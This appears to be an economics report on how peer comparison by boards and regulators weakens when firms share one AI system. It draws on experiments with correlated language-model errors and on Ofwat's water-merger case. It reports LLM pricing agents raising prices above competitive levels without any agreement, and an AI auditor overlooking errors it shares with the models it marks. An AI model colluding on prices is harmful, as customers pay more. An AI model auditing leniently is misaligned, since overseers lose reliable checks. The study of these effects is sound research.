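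A single decision-maker would also choose joint shirking in the two-agent model at g = 0.04, where it pays each agent 2.5, compared with 0.5 for joint work. Raising the bonus for succeeding where the peer fails to 25 widens the gap, with joint shirking paying 5 and joint work 2. An agent gets the bonus only when one succeeds and the other fails. This happens 40% of the time when both shirk but only 24% when both work, because two working agents usually both succeed. Fleckinger and colleagues show that a bonus of this kind can withstand collusion only if the success probabilities of a working and a shirking agent add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.2. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, a bonus could prevent joint shirking, but it would have to be 11.1, compared with 6.7 when the agents choose separately.

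### When shared software produces matching choices

Installing the same software everywhere is not enough to produce these results. Suppose each firm in Shleifer's scheme has its own copy of an AI system, told to maximise that firm's profit and to take the other firms' costs as given. Every copy would cut its firm's cost to 10, just as a good manager would. Their choices would match, and customers would pay 150. The incentive to cut costs fails if one operator sets a policy for all the firms, if the copies make an agreement, or if each copy reasons that the others will decide as it does, so it cannot gain by cutting costs.

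A small chance of matching can already spoil a bonus scheme. In the two-agent model at g = 0.04, suppose the party that configures one agent believes the following. With probability s the peer will make the same choice as this agent, whatever that choice is, and otherwise the peer will work. If the agent works, it wins the bonus B with probability 0.12. If it shirks, it wins with probability 0.20 when the peer shirks too and 0.04 when the peer works. Working is the better choice if

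0.12B − 1 ≥ [0.20s + 0.04(1 − s)]B, which means B ≥ 12.5 / (1 − 2s).

At s = 0.25 the bonus has to double to 25, and at s = 0.5 no bonus is large enough. Under comparison, the principal's expected payment is 1.5 / (1 − 2s) per agent, while paying agents on their own results costs 2 whatever s is. With these numbers, comparison costs more once s exceeds 0.125, so the principal should stop using it at that point.

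People do not coordinate perfectly even when it is easy. In the laboratory experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, students played managers in groups of two or three for at least 20 rounds. They could chat before every round and faced no penalty for colluding. Under Shleifer's kind of yardstick, everybody in a group chose the cost that suited managers best in 52.8% of rounds. This kept the average price at 9.71, when separate choices should have brought it down to 1. Full collusion was equally common under an industry-wide average. Potters and colleagues had earlier studied pairs of equal firms and found perfect collusion more often under Shleifer's yardstick than under an industry-wide average. Copies of one AI system might coordinate better than students, but they might also follow their separate instructions more faithfully, and an experiment on students can't show which.

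When firms make the same choices, comparing them can also fail even if nobody gains from the matching. Farrell, in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, an unfinished 1983 article, considers a firm that can use either of two production techniques. Each is cheap with probability p and expensive otherwise. The manager can pick one blindly, or make the effort to investigate one and switch to the other if the first is expensive. The shareholders can't see whether the manager investigated.

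With p at 0.1 and a fairly burdensome investigation, a monopoly's shareholders would have to pay the manager, on average, about 4,200 times the ordinary salary to make investigation worthwhile. If a rival's manager is investigating the same two techniques, 2.72 times the salary is enough. The shareholders threaten a severe penalty if their firm has high costs while the rival has low ones, and a manager who investigates never has to pay it. Farrell notes that this works because the managers choose among the same techniques and do not collude.

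Let p be one half. If the rival investigates, a manager who picks blindly has high costs while the rival has low costs a quarter of the time. If the rival also picks blindly, but separately, this still happens one time in eight, so the threat of a penalty still works. Suppose instead that both managers leave the choice to the same AI system, which always picks the first technique without investigating. Their costs are always equal, so the penalty never applies. Half the time both firms have high costs, and in half of those cases the other technique had low costs. Had the managers picked blindly but separately, they would sometimes have chosen different techniques, and sooner or later a difference in costs would have exposed them.

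### Rewarding the firms together

If peers' conduct moves together, a principal may do better to reward them for joint success than to set them against each other. Suppose a single party decides for both agents in the two-agent model and keeps what they earn. With g at 0.04, a joint bonus W, paid only when both succeed, makes it prefer joint work to joint shirking if

0.68W − 2 ≥ 0.20W, which means W ≥ 4.17.

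The party then keeps a surplus of 0.42 per agent, less than the 0.5 each agent keeps under comparison when the two choose separately, and the 1 each keeps under pay on own results. Fleckinger and colleagues prove that a joint reward is best when agents have unrelated luck, observe each other's effort and act as one.

Joint rewards can be better even without such coordination. Fleckinger (2012), in *Correlation and relative performance evaluation*, argued that the common rule of using more competition when results are more correlated does not always hold. If the correlation between the agents' results depends on their effort, the best scheme generally mixes comparison with joint rewards. When the principal cannot fine agents, a higher correlation between the results of agents who exert effort tends to favour joint rewards.

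The two-agent model shows how this can happen. Up to now g has been 0.04 whether the agents worked or not. Suppose instead that it is 0.04 when both work and zero when either shirks, perhaps because agents that both work follow the same procedure, which suits the same occasions. Two working agents produce the same results as before, with a correlation of 0.25. But an agent that shirks while its peer works now wins alone with probability 0.08, up from 0.04. To keep the agent working, the bonus for winning alone has to rise to 25, which raises the agent's surplus to 2. Paying each agent a bonus of 2.78 when both succeed also induces the agent to work, and leaves it a surplus of only 0.89.

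So the same observed correlation can call for opposite pay schemes. To choose between them, the principal has to know what the results would look like if one agent shirked, which a record of hard-working agents doesn't show.

A joint reward would not reveal the shared loss. If the target is 85 and every firm earns 88, the firms have succeeded together, and the principal needs another source of information to learn that the target should have been 100.

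### What is left of market pressure

Even if the board and the regulator notice nothing, customers can move to a firm that wastes less. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) models this discipline for firms whose costs have a common component. When costs fall across these firms, those that maximise profit expand, and their extra output lowers the market price. The manager of a firm that does not maximise profit then has less room for waste than if costs had fallen in that firm alone.

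Suppose a product has a price of 12 and a unit cost of 10, and cheaper energy cuts the cost to 8. If profit-maximising rivals expand until the price is 10, a firm with a wasteful manager needs the whole saving to keep its margin at 2. If the same AI system runs every firm and spends the saving on expensive suppliers, there are no such rivals, and no firm has a reason to expand. The price stays at 12 and the margin at 2, so owners see their usual profit and customers never get the lower price.

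Hart's mechanism therefore depends on at least some firms being free of the failing. In the example of firms earning 88, an entrant that buys the same AI system has the same loss, and an entrant without AI earns 80 and can't undercut anyone. The pressure has to come from an entrant that matches the system's abilities without its failing, or from an existing firm that finds the failing and removes it. Such an existing firm could earn up to 12 more than its rivals, which is a large reward for searching. But until it finds something, a firm that spends 3 on the search earns 3 less than its peers, and comparing itself with them gives it no hint that there is anything to find.

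Market competition may not restrain managers in the first place. In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, Scharfstein (1988) showed that competition can make the incentive problem worse, and traced the difference from Hart's result to different assumptions about what managers want. He concluded that economists did not yet understand precisely how competition affects incentives. Applying either result to an AI system is harder still because nobody knows which assumption about managers' preferences, if any, describes how the system behaves. The loss of market pressure is therefore much less certain than the failure of detection, which follows from subtraction alone.

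An industry can also settle at a low standard without any coordination. Farrell suspected that of two industries with identical prospects, one might be generally efficient and the other generally inefficient, since a manager has to search hard only when in real danger of falling behind the best firm. He did not prove this, but the best-practice yardstick studied by Dijkstra and colleagues gives a clear example. It sets every price at the lowest cost in the industry, so a firm that cuts its cost below the others lowers its own price by the same amount and gains nothing. With the numbers in their experiment, all firms can in theory remain at any common cost between 0, which is best for society, and 12, which is best for managers. If one AI system gave every firm the same starting point, the industry could well stay there.

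### Where only some firms share the system

Boards and regulators can still compare firms to find the laggards in an industry when every firm uses the same AI system, because a loss specific to one firm still shows up in the comparison. If a firm earns 83 while the others earn 88, the cause could be poor instructions to the system, bad data or a manager who overrules it at the wrong moments.

If only some of a firm's peers use the same AI system, comparing the firm with its peers reveals part of the shared loss. Suppose the other peers can earn just as much and do not have the failing. If a fraction f of the peers share the system, the peer average falls by f times the shared loss, so the firm trails that average by 1 − f times the loss. With a shared loss of 12 points, the firm trails by 6 points if half its peers share the system and by 1.2 if nine out of ten do. A board would hardly notice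 a gap of 1.2 points if each firm's own luck typically moves its results by 10.

The incentive to cut costs weakens gradually too. In the model by Dijkstra and colleagues, when the regulator sets one price from the industry's weighted average cost, a firm with a larger market share chooses a higher cost because its own cost has more influence on the price. With the numbers from their experiment, a firm chooses a cost of 12 times its market share, which is 4 for a firm with a third of the market and 8 for one with two thirds. A decision-maker that set a common cost for several smaller firms would choose as if they were one firm with their combined market share.

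Under Shleifer's own scheme, the stakes fall as more firms share a decision-maker. Take ten firms from the earlier example, with k of them under one decision-maker and the rest cutting their unit cost to 10. If the k firms leave theirs at 20, each finds (k − 1) of its nine comparators doing the same, and loses

50 × (10 − k) / 9.

A firm that decides alone loses 50 if it doesn't cut its costs. If one decision-maker controls four of the ten firms, each of them loses 33. The loss falls to less than 6 with nine firms and to zero with all ten. A decision-maker that cares only about profit will still cut costs fully as long as at least one firm is outside its control, however small the loss from not doing so. But suppose it can only cut costs to 10 or leave them at 20, and leaving them saves it trouble worth 20 per firm. It will then cut costs if it controls six firms, where each would lose 22,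 but not if it controls seven, where each would lose 17.

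## Experiments: how independently AI models decide

Theory does not settle how often AI systems make the same mistakes, or whether their choices move together when one firm's result depends on another's. Researchers have measured both, but with test questions and simulated markets rather than in working firms. Many of the measurements compare models from different providers. These comparisons matter to a board whose rivals have bought a different system, because the board may consider those rivals independent comparators.

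### Test questions and job applications

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% on the first, where most questions had ten options, and 33% on the second, where all had four. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the models scored 0.34 and 0.40. Shared flaws in the models need not explain all of this agreement, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone.

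More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the second leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. That estimate rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but a shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. Common origin mattered more on the first leaderboard, which covers open models. A shared developer added 7 points there and a shared base architecture 8, compared with 5 for high accuracy in both models. A firm that replaces a weak model with a strong one should therefore make fewer mistakes, but rivals with strong models will tend to share more of the mistakes that remain.

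Models from different providers can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

The same team also tested résumé screening, a task that firms already delegate to AI. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how strongly the models' own mistakes are correlated, because the ratings are subjective and a misjudgment by the human rater counts as an error by every model.

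The researchers then simulated firms hiring for the same kind of job from the same pool of applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its ranking. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model drawn at random from those tested, about 20% got no interview, as many as if only five or six firms had ranked at random. If all twenty firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and the other 75% would get no interview. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but the firms' rankings were still far from independent. The exclusion rate does not measure error, because twenty firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject the same people.

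Shared errors also weaken one model's check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. The overstatement was larger for models from its own provider. An owner who uses one AI system to audit another can expect the auditor to miss some failings the two share.

### Forecasts of real events

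Businesses often act on forecasts, so forecasting is a more relevant test than exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with outcomes already known, to three models that newer ones have since replaced: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's error was the probability it gave to yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, 0.75 for OpenAI's and Google's, and 0.74 for Anthropic's and Google's.

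Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore repeated the calculation without the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with near certainty. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter removes only the most obvious cases, since it would not catch a question whose answer was in the training data of just one or two of the models.

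Luck also contributes to these correlations. Suppose three perfect forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Whichever way it lands, all three make the same error, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although nobody could have done better. In a comparison of firms, that would be a common shock and not a failing. But luck can't explain all of the models' errors. The Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so nearly half of that model's squared error was avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news. Spiro also cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, whose errors include luck too, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is only rough.

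Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved somewhat towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro could not distinguish the models' separate influence from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so managers who take a model's forecast on trust could well be more affected.

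A comparison by topic suggests that people may have influenced the models instead. Before ChatGPT's launch, the community's errors across five topics already followed much the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87), but the resemblance disappeared on questions resolved after the launch (−0.28). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five topics are very few, but if the conclusion is right, a firm run entirely by people could share some of an AI system's failings. The firm would still count as an independent comparator, but a board would learn less from the comparison than it might hope.

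### Copies of one model, and attempts to make them differ

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the same model with different models. It used four small open models and questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The average error correlation between separate runs of the same model was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between different models it was 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of comparators, ten agents running the same model count as 1.4 independent agents, and ten running different models count as 2.2.

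Ten copies of Llama also bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where prices combine the traders' opinions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. In a further test with 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. These figures may overstate the problem for business decisions, because questions about misconceptions target mistakes that many people make and that models could all have learned from the same texts.

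Firms that buy the same model will give it different instructions, and there is some evidence that this makes errors less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as with a different model, with no loss of accuracy. Making the output more random also reduced the correlation, to 0.21 at the highest setting, but accuracy then fell to 62%. A principal gains little from a comparator that differs from the other firms only because it makes worse decisions.

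Further training can have the opposite effect. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns to produce the preferred kind. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Both versions also became more accurate. All the copies compared had received the same training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each firm trained its copy on its own records. Kim and colleagues found that models with a common base architecture make errors that are more alike, even allowing for a common developer. This suggests that training on each firm's records would leave some of the similarity.

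A principal who wants a comparator with different failings needs a way to recognise one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried comparing the models' writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them on a computer, separately and in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers repeated the process with the characters of each text scrambled, to allow for similarities that came only from how often each character occurred.

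The resulting distance between two models helped to predict how often they gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.086 among the most distant pairs and 0.167 among the closest. Similarity of meaning was almost no help in predicting it, with figures of 0.139 for the least similar pairs and 0.141 for the most similar. After allowing for meaning and ability, the rank correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22, which is fairly weak, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

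Tieman and Markou measured chance agreement partly by how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer. This removes part of any mistake that all 38 models share, so the result can help a principal choose between comparators but understates how much the models all get wrong. Tieman and Markou also tested the models without the memory and tools that a firm would normally add.

| What the researchers compared | Error correlation | Ten comparators count as |
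|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| Copies with different roles, misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Different small models, misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.19 |
| Different models, résumés (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Different providers, forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.26 |

The last two rows use the same formula on correlations that also include human misjudgement or luck, so the true effective numbers are probably higher. But the correction would have to be large to make ten AI-run firms as informative as ten independent ones.

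### Students under yardstick regulation

Errors on test questions don't show what firms will do when their profits depend on one another. The evidence on yardstick competition comes from experiments on people. Potters and colleagues tested their model on 29 pairs of students, with each student managing a regulated monopoly for 50 rounds. In every round, both students chose a cost level at the same time. Sixteen pairs played under Shleifer's yardstick. For the other thirteen pairs, each firm's price limit was the average of the two firms' costs.

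Managers who choose separately should settle on a cost of 13.1 under the average and 4 under Shleifer's yardstick. Joint choice leads to 20 under both. In the experiment, costs under Shleifer's yardstick rose from about 13 to a mean of 18.4 by round 40, while costs under the average peaked at 16.8.

| Result | Shleifer's yardstick | Average of both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs colluding perfectly in more than half the rounds | 56% | under 20% |
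| Average number of rounds of perfect collusion | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Total benefit to customers and managers, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |
| The same share if managers choose separately | 100% | 91% |
| Average difference between the two firms' costs | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Shleifer's yardstick wasted more, although it is the better scheme in theory. The two firms' costs were also closer together under it, as the last row shows, so a regulator looking only at that gap would have wrongly preferred it.

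The students reached similar costs by responding to each other. Under Shleifer's yardstick, the student with the lower cost raised it in the next round 58% of the time, and the student with the higher cost lowered it 43% of the time. Collusion weakened as the last round approached, which suggests the students understood that it depended on future rounds.

*Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) presents a theoretical model in which having a larger number of equal firms can make collusion easier when they all face the same yardstick. The effect appeared to be even stronger in the laboratory than the theory predicted.

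### Language models that set prices

The corresponding experiments on AI models study prices in ordinary markets. In an early experiment, Fish and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. The agents could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. Such prices hurt customers and usually benefit the firms' owners. The result matters for yardstick competition because it shows that copies of a model can arrive at matching choices without an agreement.

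Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well such pricing survives when firms differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and were not told how demand responded to price.

| Firms in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| Two agents told to value only immediate profit | about 0% |
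| One of each | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The same model evidently behaved differently when given different instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience undermine collusion, but an impatient agent may lower prices whether or not its rival is patient. Prices were 10% above the competitive level in a market with one patient and one impatient agent, close to the 11% average of the markets where both agents were patient or both were impatient. Customers seem to get hardly any protection when two firms differ only in the size of their model.

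*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared markets where every firm used the same model with markets that mixed models. Four firms sold similar products, each at a cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 2.05. Lee tested eleven combinations of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Lee scored profits on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the joint maximum.

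When all four firms used the same model, results differed greatly by model. The average index was 0.79 with Claude, 0.72 with Gemini, 0.24 with DeepSeek and −0.15 with GPT. The GPT average was negative because prices in 14 of the 20 runs drifted so far above 2.05 that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed.

| Models in the market | Index | Average of the same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
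| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 overall, compared with 0.40 for same-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest reduction came when all four firms used different models, but on Lee's main test even that reduction was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarises, had also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A regulator therefore can't assume that firms using different providers will compete.

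Having more firms did not reliably prevent high prices either. In Lee's markets, prices were about 13% above the competitive level with four DeepSeek firms and more than 40% above it with four Claude firms. Keppo and colleagues found a result close to Lee's DeepSeek figure, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four agents on a different DeepSeek model.

### A shared loss in a simulated market

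Some of Lee's markets did leave all the owners with less profit than they would have earned under competition. Every Gemini firm opened at a price of exactly 3.00 in every run, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there. Under Lee's demand formula, each firm earns 0.034 per period at that price, compared with 0.082 under competition and 0.201 at the best joint price. In their notes to themselves, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

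All four firms did equally badly, so an owner who compared them would have found nothing wrong with any one of them and could have blamed the low profits on weak demand. A firm that charged 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54, about 16 times what each firm actually earned. Comparing the firms with an independent one that charged 1.80 would have made the mistake obvious.

In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, none of the 20 runs ended with prices that high. The Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79, which gave the DeepSeek firms about 22% more profit. The owner of a Gemini firm could have seen this difference and asked about it.

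This is a very small example of the whole mechanism. The models made the decisions and failed alike, the owners lost money, and comparing the firms revealed nothing. But it happened in only four runs, with a cheap model and minimal reasoning, and the firms had no earlier sales records. An established company whose sales collapsed after a price change would have good reason to look at the price, whatever its rivals were earning.

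### Companies run by different models

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight simulated companies with equal resources into one market for 500 days. Eight different language models ran the companies, deciding on prices, purchasing, marketing, research and service. Each model could revise its plans every seven days. It had access to public market information and its own company's records, but not its rivals' private records.

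To judge a model, Yan and colleagues replaced it with an independent comparator, a company that followed fixed rules, and ran the market again. The other seven models kept their positions but could respond to the new rival. The researchers did this for each model under three sets of economic conditions, for a total of 27 markets, including those with the original line-ups.

The rule-based company came fourth out of nine, with an average loss of $47,300. GPT-6 Astra made $116,900, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,400 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000, while the other five models lost between $114,500 and $434,900. Without the rule-based company, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have ranked fourth out of eight. Its owner might have been satisfied with that rank, but the rule-based company's result shows that a company could lose much less.

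The overall ranking needs care because it mixes results from different positions and against different rivals. DeepSeek V4 Flash was $67,200 behind the rules on average across all the markets, but $13,600 ahead when the rules replaced it under the same conditions. On this closer comparison, four models did worse than the rules, down from five in the overall ranking. The researchers had also chosen the rules after trying alternatives in 75 simulated worlds, an advantage that a company entering a new market would lack.

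A comparator can also change the results it is supposed to help judge. The other seven companies together did $350,300 better when GPT-6 Astra replaced the rules, but $221,200 worse when GPT-5.6 Sol did, probably in part because Sol took more of their customers. Owners of competing firms have to allow for such effects, while a regulator comparing water companies in separate regions mostly doesn't have to.

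In all three markets with eight AI-run companies, the companies lost money overall. A firm that broke even would have looked well managed, although the losses might reflect limited demand as much as poor decisions. The losses also don't show the effect of a shared AI system, since every company used a different model. Yan and colleagues' method could measure that effect if all eight companies used copies of one model and the rules then replaced one copy.

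### When a shared mistake becomes a shared loss

The cost of a shared mistake depends on the decision. In Lee's market, if all four firms charged 2.15 instead of the best joint price of 2.05, each would lose less than 2% of its profit. At 3.00, each would lose 83%. In both cases the models agree completely on a wrong price, so a measure of agreement would give both mistakes the same score.

Errors on individual questions may also cancel out over a year. Two firms seldom face exactly the same decision, so even if their systems would make the same mistake on the same case, the firms' results may be quite unrelated if the systems overestimate as often as they underestimate. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. Spiro found one in all three forecasting models, which overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

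Suppose a firm can invest 40 in a project that returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. An AI system that overestimates every chance by 10 points will also accept projects with chances between 30% and 40%, which lose 5 each on average. With 20 such projects a year, the firm loses 100. Rivals whose systems had the same bias would lose about as much if they saw a similar mix of projects, even if no two firms considered the same one. So firms can share a large loss even when their systems' errors on individual cases have a low correlation.

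Running a firm also differs from answering benchmark questions because the firm sees the results of its decisions and can correct them. It is uncertain how much AI agents would do this. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude adjusted their prices often during the first 30 periods, but afterwards changed them in only 8% and 3% of periods, respectively. Once a market had settled at a bad price, the agents might not have tried another even after more months of poor results.

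## The record of peer comparison in real industries

Regulators and boards have compared firms run by human managers for decades. Their record can show how much a principal loses when a comparator disappears, and whether comparison has concealed failings that firms shared for reasons other than running the same AI, but it can't show whether AI systems fail alike. Water in England and Wales is the main case, because the regulator Ofwat relies heavily on comparison and a special law protects its ability to compare.

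### How Ofwat uses comparison

Each water company is close to a monopoly in its region, so households can't leave a badly managed one. Every five years Ofwat sets a limit on what each company can charge, starting from an allowance for its costs. The allowance covers routine operation and maintenance (base costs), new or better infrastructure (enhancement costs) and services to households such as billing (retail costs).

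For base costs, Ofwat estimates how all the companies' past spending varies with local conditions, such as population density and the number of pumping stations. It uses the resulting formulas to predict what a company of average efficiency would spend in each region. Ofwat then chooses a benchmark among the companies that spent less than predicted, and expects less efficient companies to catch up. In its 2019 review the benchmark was the fourth most efficient company, and Ofwat has also used the upper quartile and the median.

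Suppose the formulas predict costs of 200 for a company in hilly country, and the benchmark company spends 5% less than its own prediction. The hilly company's allowance is then 190, even if it spends 210. As in Shleifer's scheme, the allowance depends mostly on what other companies spend. Companies can claim more if their circumstances are unusual. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), a review led by Jon Cunliffe for the UK and Welsh governments, puts these claims at about 6.5% of base spending in the 2024 price review, up from less than 1% in 2019.

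Ofwat also compares companies on service. It sets industry targets for matters such as leakage and supply interruptions based on what the better companies achieve, and lets companies charge more or less depending on whether they beat their targets. For customer service, it adjusts what companies can charge based on how they perform relative to each other, without setting a target. If every company's customer service got worse by the same amount, those adjustments would barely change.

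Comparison worked well after a sudden thaw in March 2018 left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours. Ofwat found that some companies had prepared well while others had performed badly, and it made four of the poor performers submit externally audited action plans. Those four could not blame the weather alone, because other companies had coped with it.

### A law that protects comparators

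Competition authorities normally assess whether a merger will leave customers with less choice. Households cannot choose their water company, so the law instead protects Ofwat's ability to compare companies. When two water companies with turnovers above £10 million merge, the CMA must refer the merger for an in-depth investigation if it is likely to harm that ability, unless the benefits to customers outweigh the harm.

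In January 2024 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought SES Water, which supplies about 750,000 people in and around Surrey. Ofwat then had 17 comparators, including Bristol Water, which Pennon had already bought but Ofwat still counted separately. Pennon's consultants, Oxera, estimated that losing any one of the 17 would raise the standard error of Ofwat's cost models, a measure of their imprecision, by between 0% and 5%. Ofwat accepted the estimate, which the published documents give only as this range.

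A simple average gives a similar figure. If errors are independent, a merger that reduces the number of firms from 17 to 16 raises the typical error of the average by about 3%, a factor of √(17/16). The formula for the effective number of comparators shows that a small correlation between firms' errors would raise it by the same amount without any merger.

| Change from 17 independent companies | Effective number | Rise in the average's typical error |
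|---|---|---|
| One company disappears | 16 | 3% |
| Error correlation of 0.004 | 16 | 3% |
| Error correlation of 0.05 | 9.4 | 34% |
| Error correlation of 0.2 | 4.0 | 105% |

Ofwat's method is more complicated than an average, and nobody knows how correlated the errors would be among water companies that used the same AI system. But the experiments on AI models mostly found correlations well above 0.2, so the loss could be many times larger than the one that troubled Ofwat. The merger law would not apply to this loss, because the law covers companies that cease to be distinct enterprises, and separately owned companies remain distinct even if they buy the same software.

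Ofwat also wants many comparators because having more companies makes it more likely that a few will set a demanding standard. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of finding a much cheaper way of working before the next review. If 17 companies search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. With 16 companies it is 56%. If one AI system searched for all of them and always reached the same answer, the chance would be 5%.

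### Pennon's case and Ofwat's

Oxera's general estimate did not account for what kind of company SES was. Pennon argued that the actual merger would do less harm, and might even help. SES had high costs for its circumstances, while South West Water had low ones. When Oxera replaced the two with a single merged company in Ofwat's models, the confidence intervals around predicted costs narrowed by 5–10% on average.

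Suppose, for example, that SES spends 15% more than the models predict, and South West Water, four times its size, spends 8% less. If they merge, the combined company spends 3.4% less than predicted. The predictions look more precise because one company that fits the models well has replaced two that fitted them badly, but the regulator can no longer see that one was unusually efficient and the other unusually inefficient. The CMA's *Decision on duty to refer* (2024) gives this as a reason to distrust the apparent gain. A large difference between similar companies may reveal inefficiency, or an important cause of costs that the model leaves out. The same false precision would arise if the companies' results moved closer together because they shared an AI system.

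The average also hid losses of precision for particular companies. Ofwat has to set an allowance for each company, so it repeated Oxera's calculation for each of 15 companies in each of 24 models. Precision got worse in 204 of the 360 predictions, or 57%. For one company it got worse in 20 of the 24 models, and for two others in only 8. Ofwat considered it material if a confidence interval widened by more than two percentage points, though it acknowledged that combining several models would soften the effect. The intervals were already wide, largely because there were so few companies.

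Pennon's other main argument was that the merger would make the cost benchmark more demanding. Oxera found this in 80–90% of the scenarios it tested, using the upper quartile or a similar measure as the benchmark. Ofwat called most of this gain a "formula effect". Among 17 companies, the upper quartile is exactly the fifth most efficient. Among 16, it lies a quarter of the way from the fifth to the fourth. If the fourth company spends 6% less than predicted and the fifth 4% less, the benchmark moves from 4% to 4.5% below predicted costs, and every other company has to save more even though no company has become more efficient. Ofwat argued that the merger could not improve the evidence on what efficient companies achieve and might weaken it. But it expected little harm to the benchmark, because SES was too small to make the merged company much less efficient than South West Water.

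SES was expensive to run, but it performed strongly on every common service measure except water use per person, and Ofwat had used its results to hold other companies to account. Oxera replied that South West Water was catching up and that the companies' plans showed performance converging. Ofwat accepted that performance had converged on unplanned outages but saw no clear sign of convergence on other measures, and it gave less weight to companies' forecasts than to their results.

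SES was also useful for judging unpaid bills, which make up 30–40% of retail costs. Water companies can't legally cut off a household that doesn't pay, so comparisons with other industries are of limited help. SES was one of the few companies with both low bills and customers in relatively prosperous areas. A company that performs poorly on costs can therefore be well worth keeping as a comparator.

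Pennon expected the merger to save £10.5 million a year by its fourth year and offered customers about half of the savings. The CMA found too little evidence that the benefits would outweigh the harm. Pennon had already accepted that the case for an in-depth investigation was strong enough, and had asked to move directly to remedies. In May 2024 it offered to keep reporting SES's figures separately. The CMA accepted the offer in June and did not open the investigation, according to its *Decision on acceptance of undertakings in lieu of reference* (2024).

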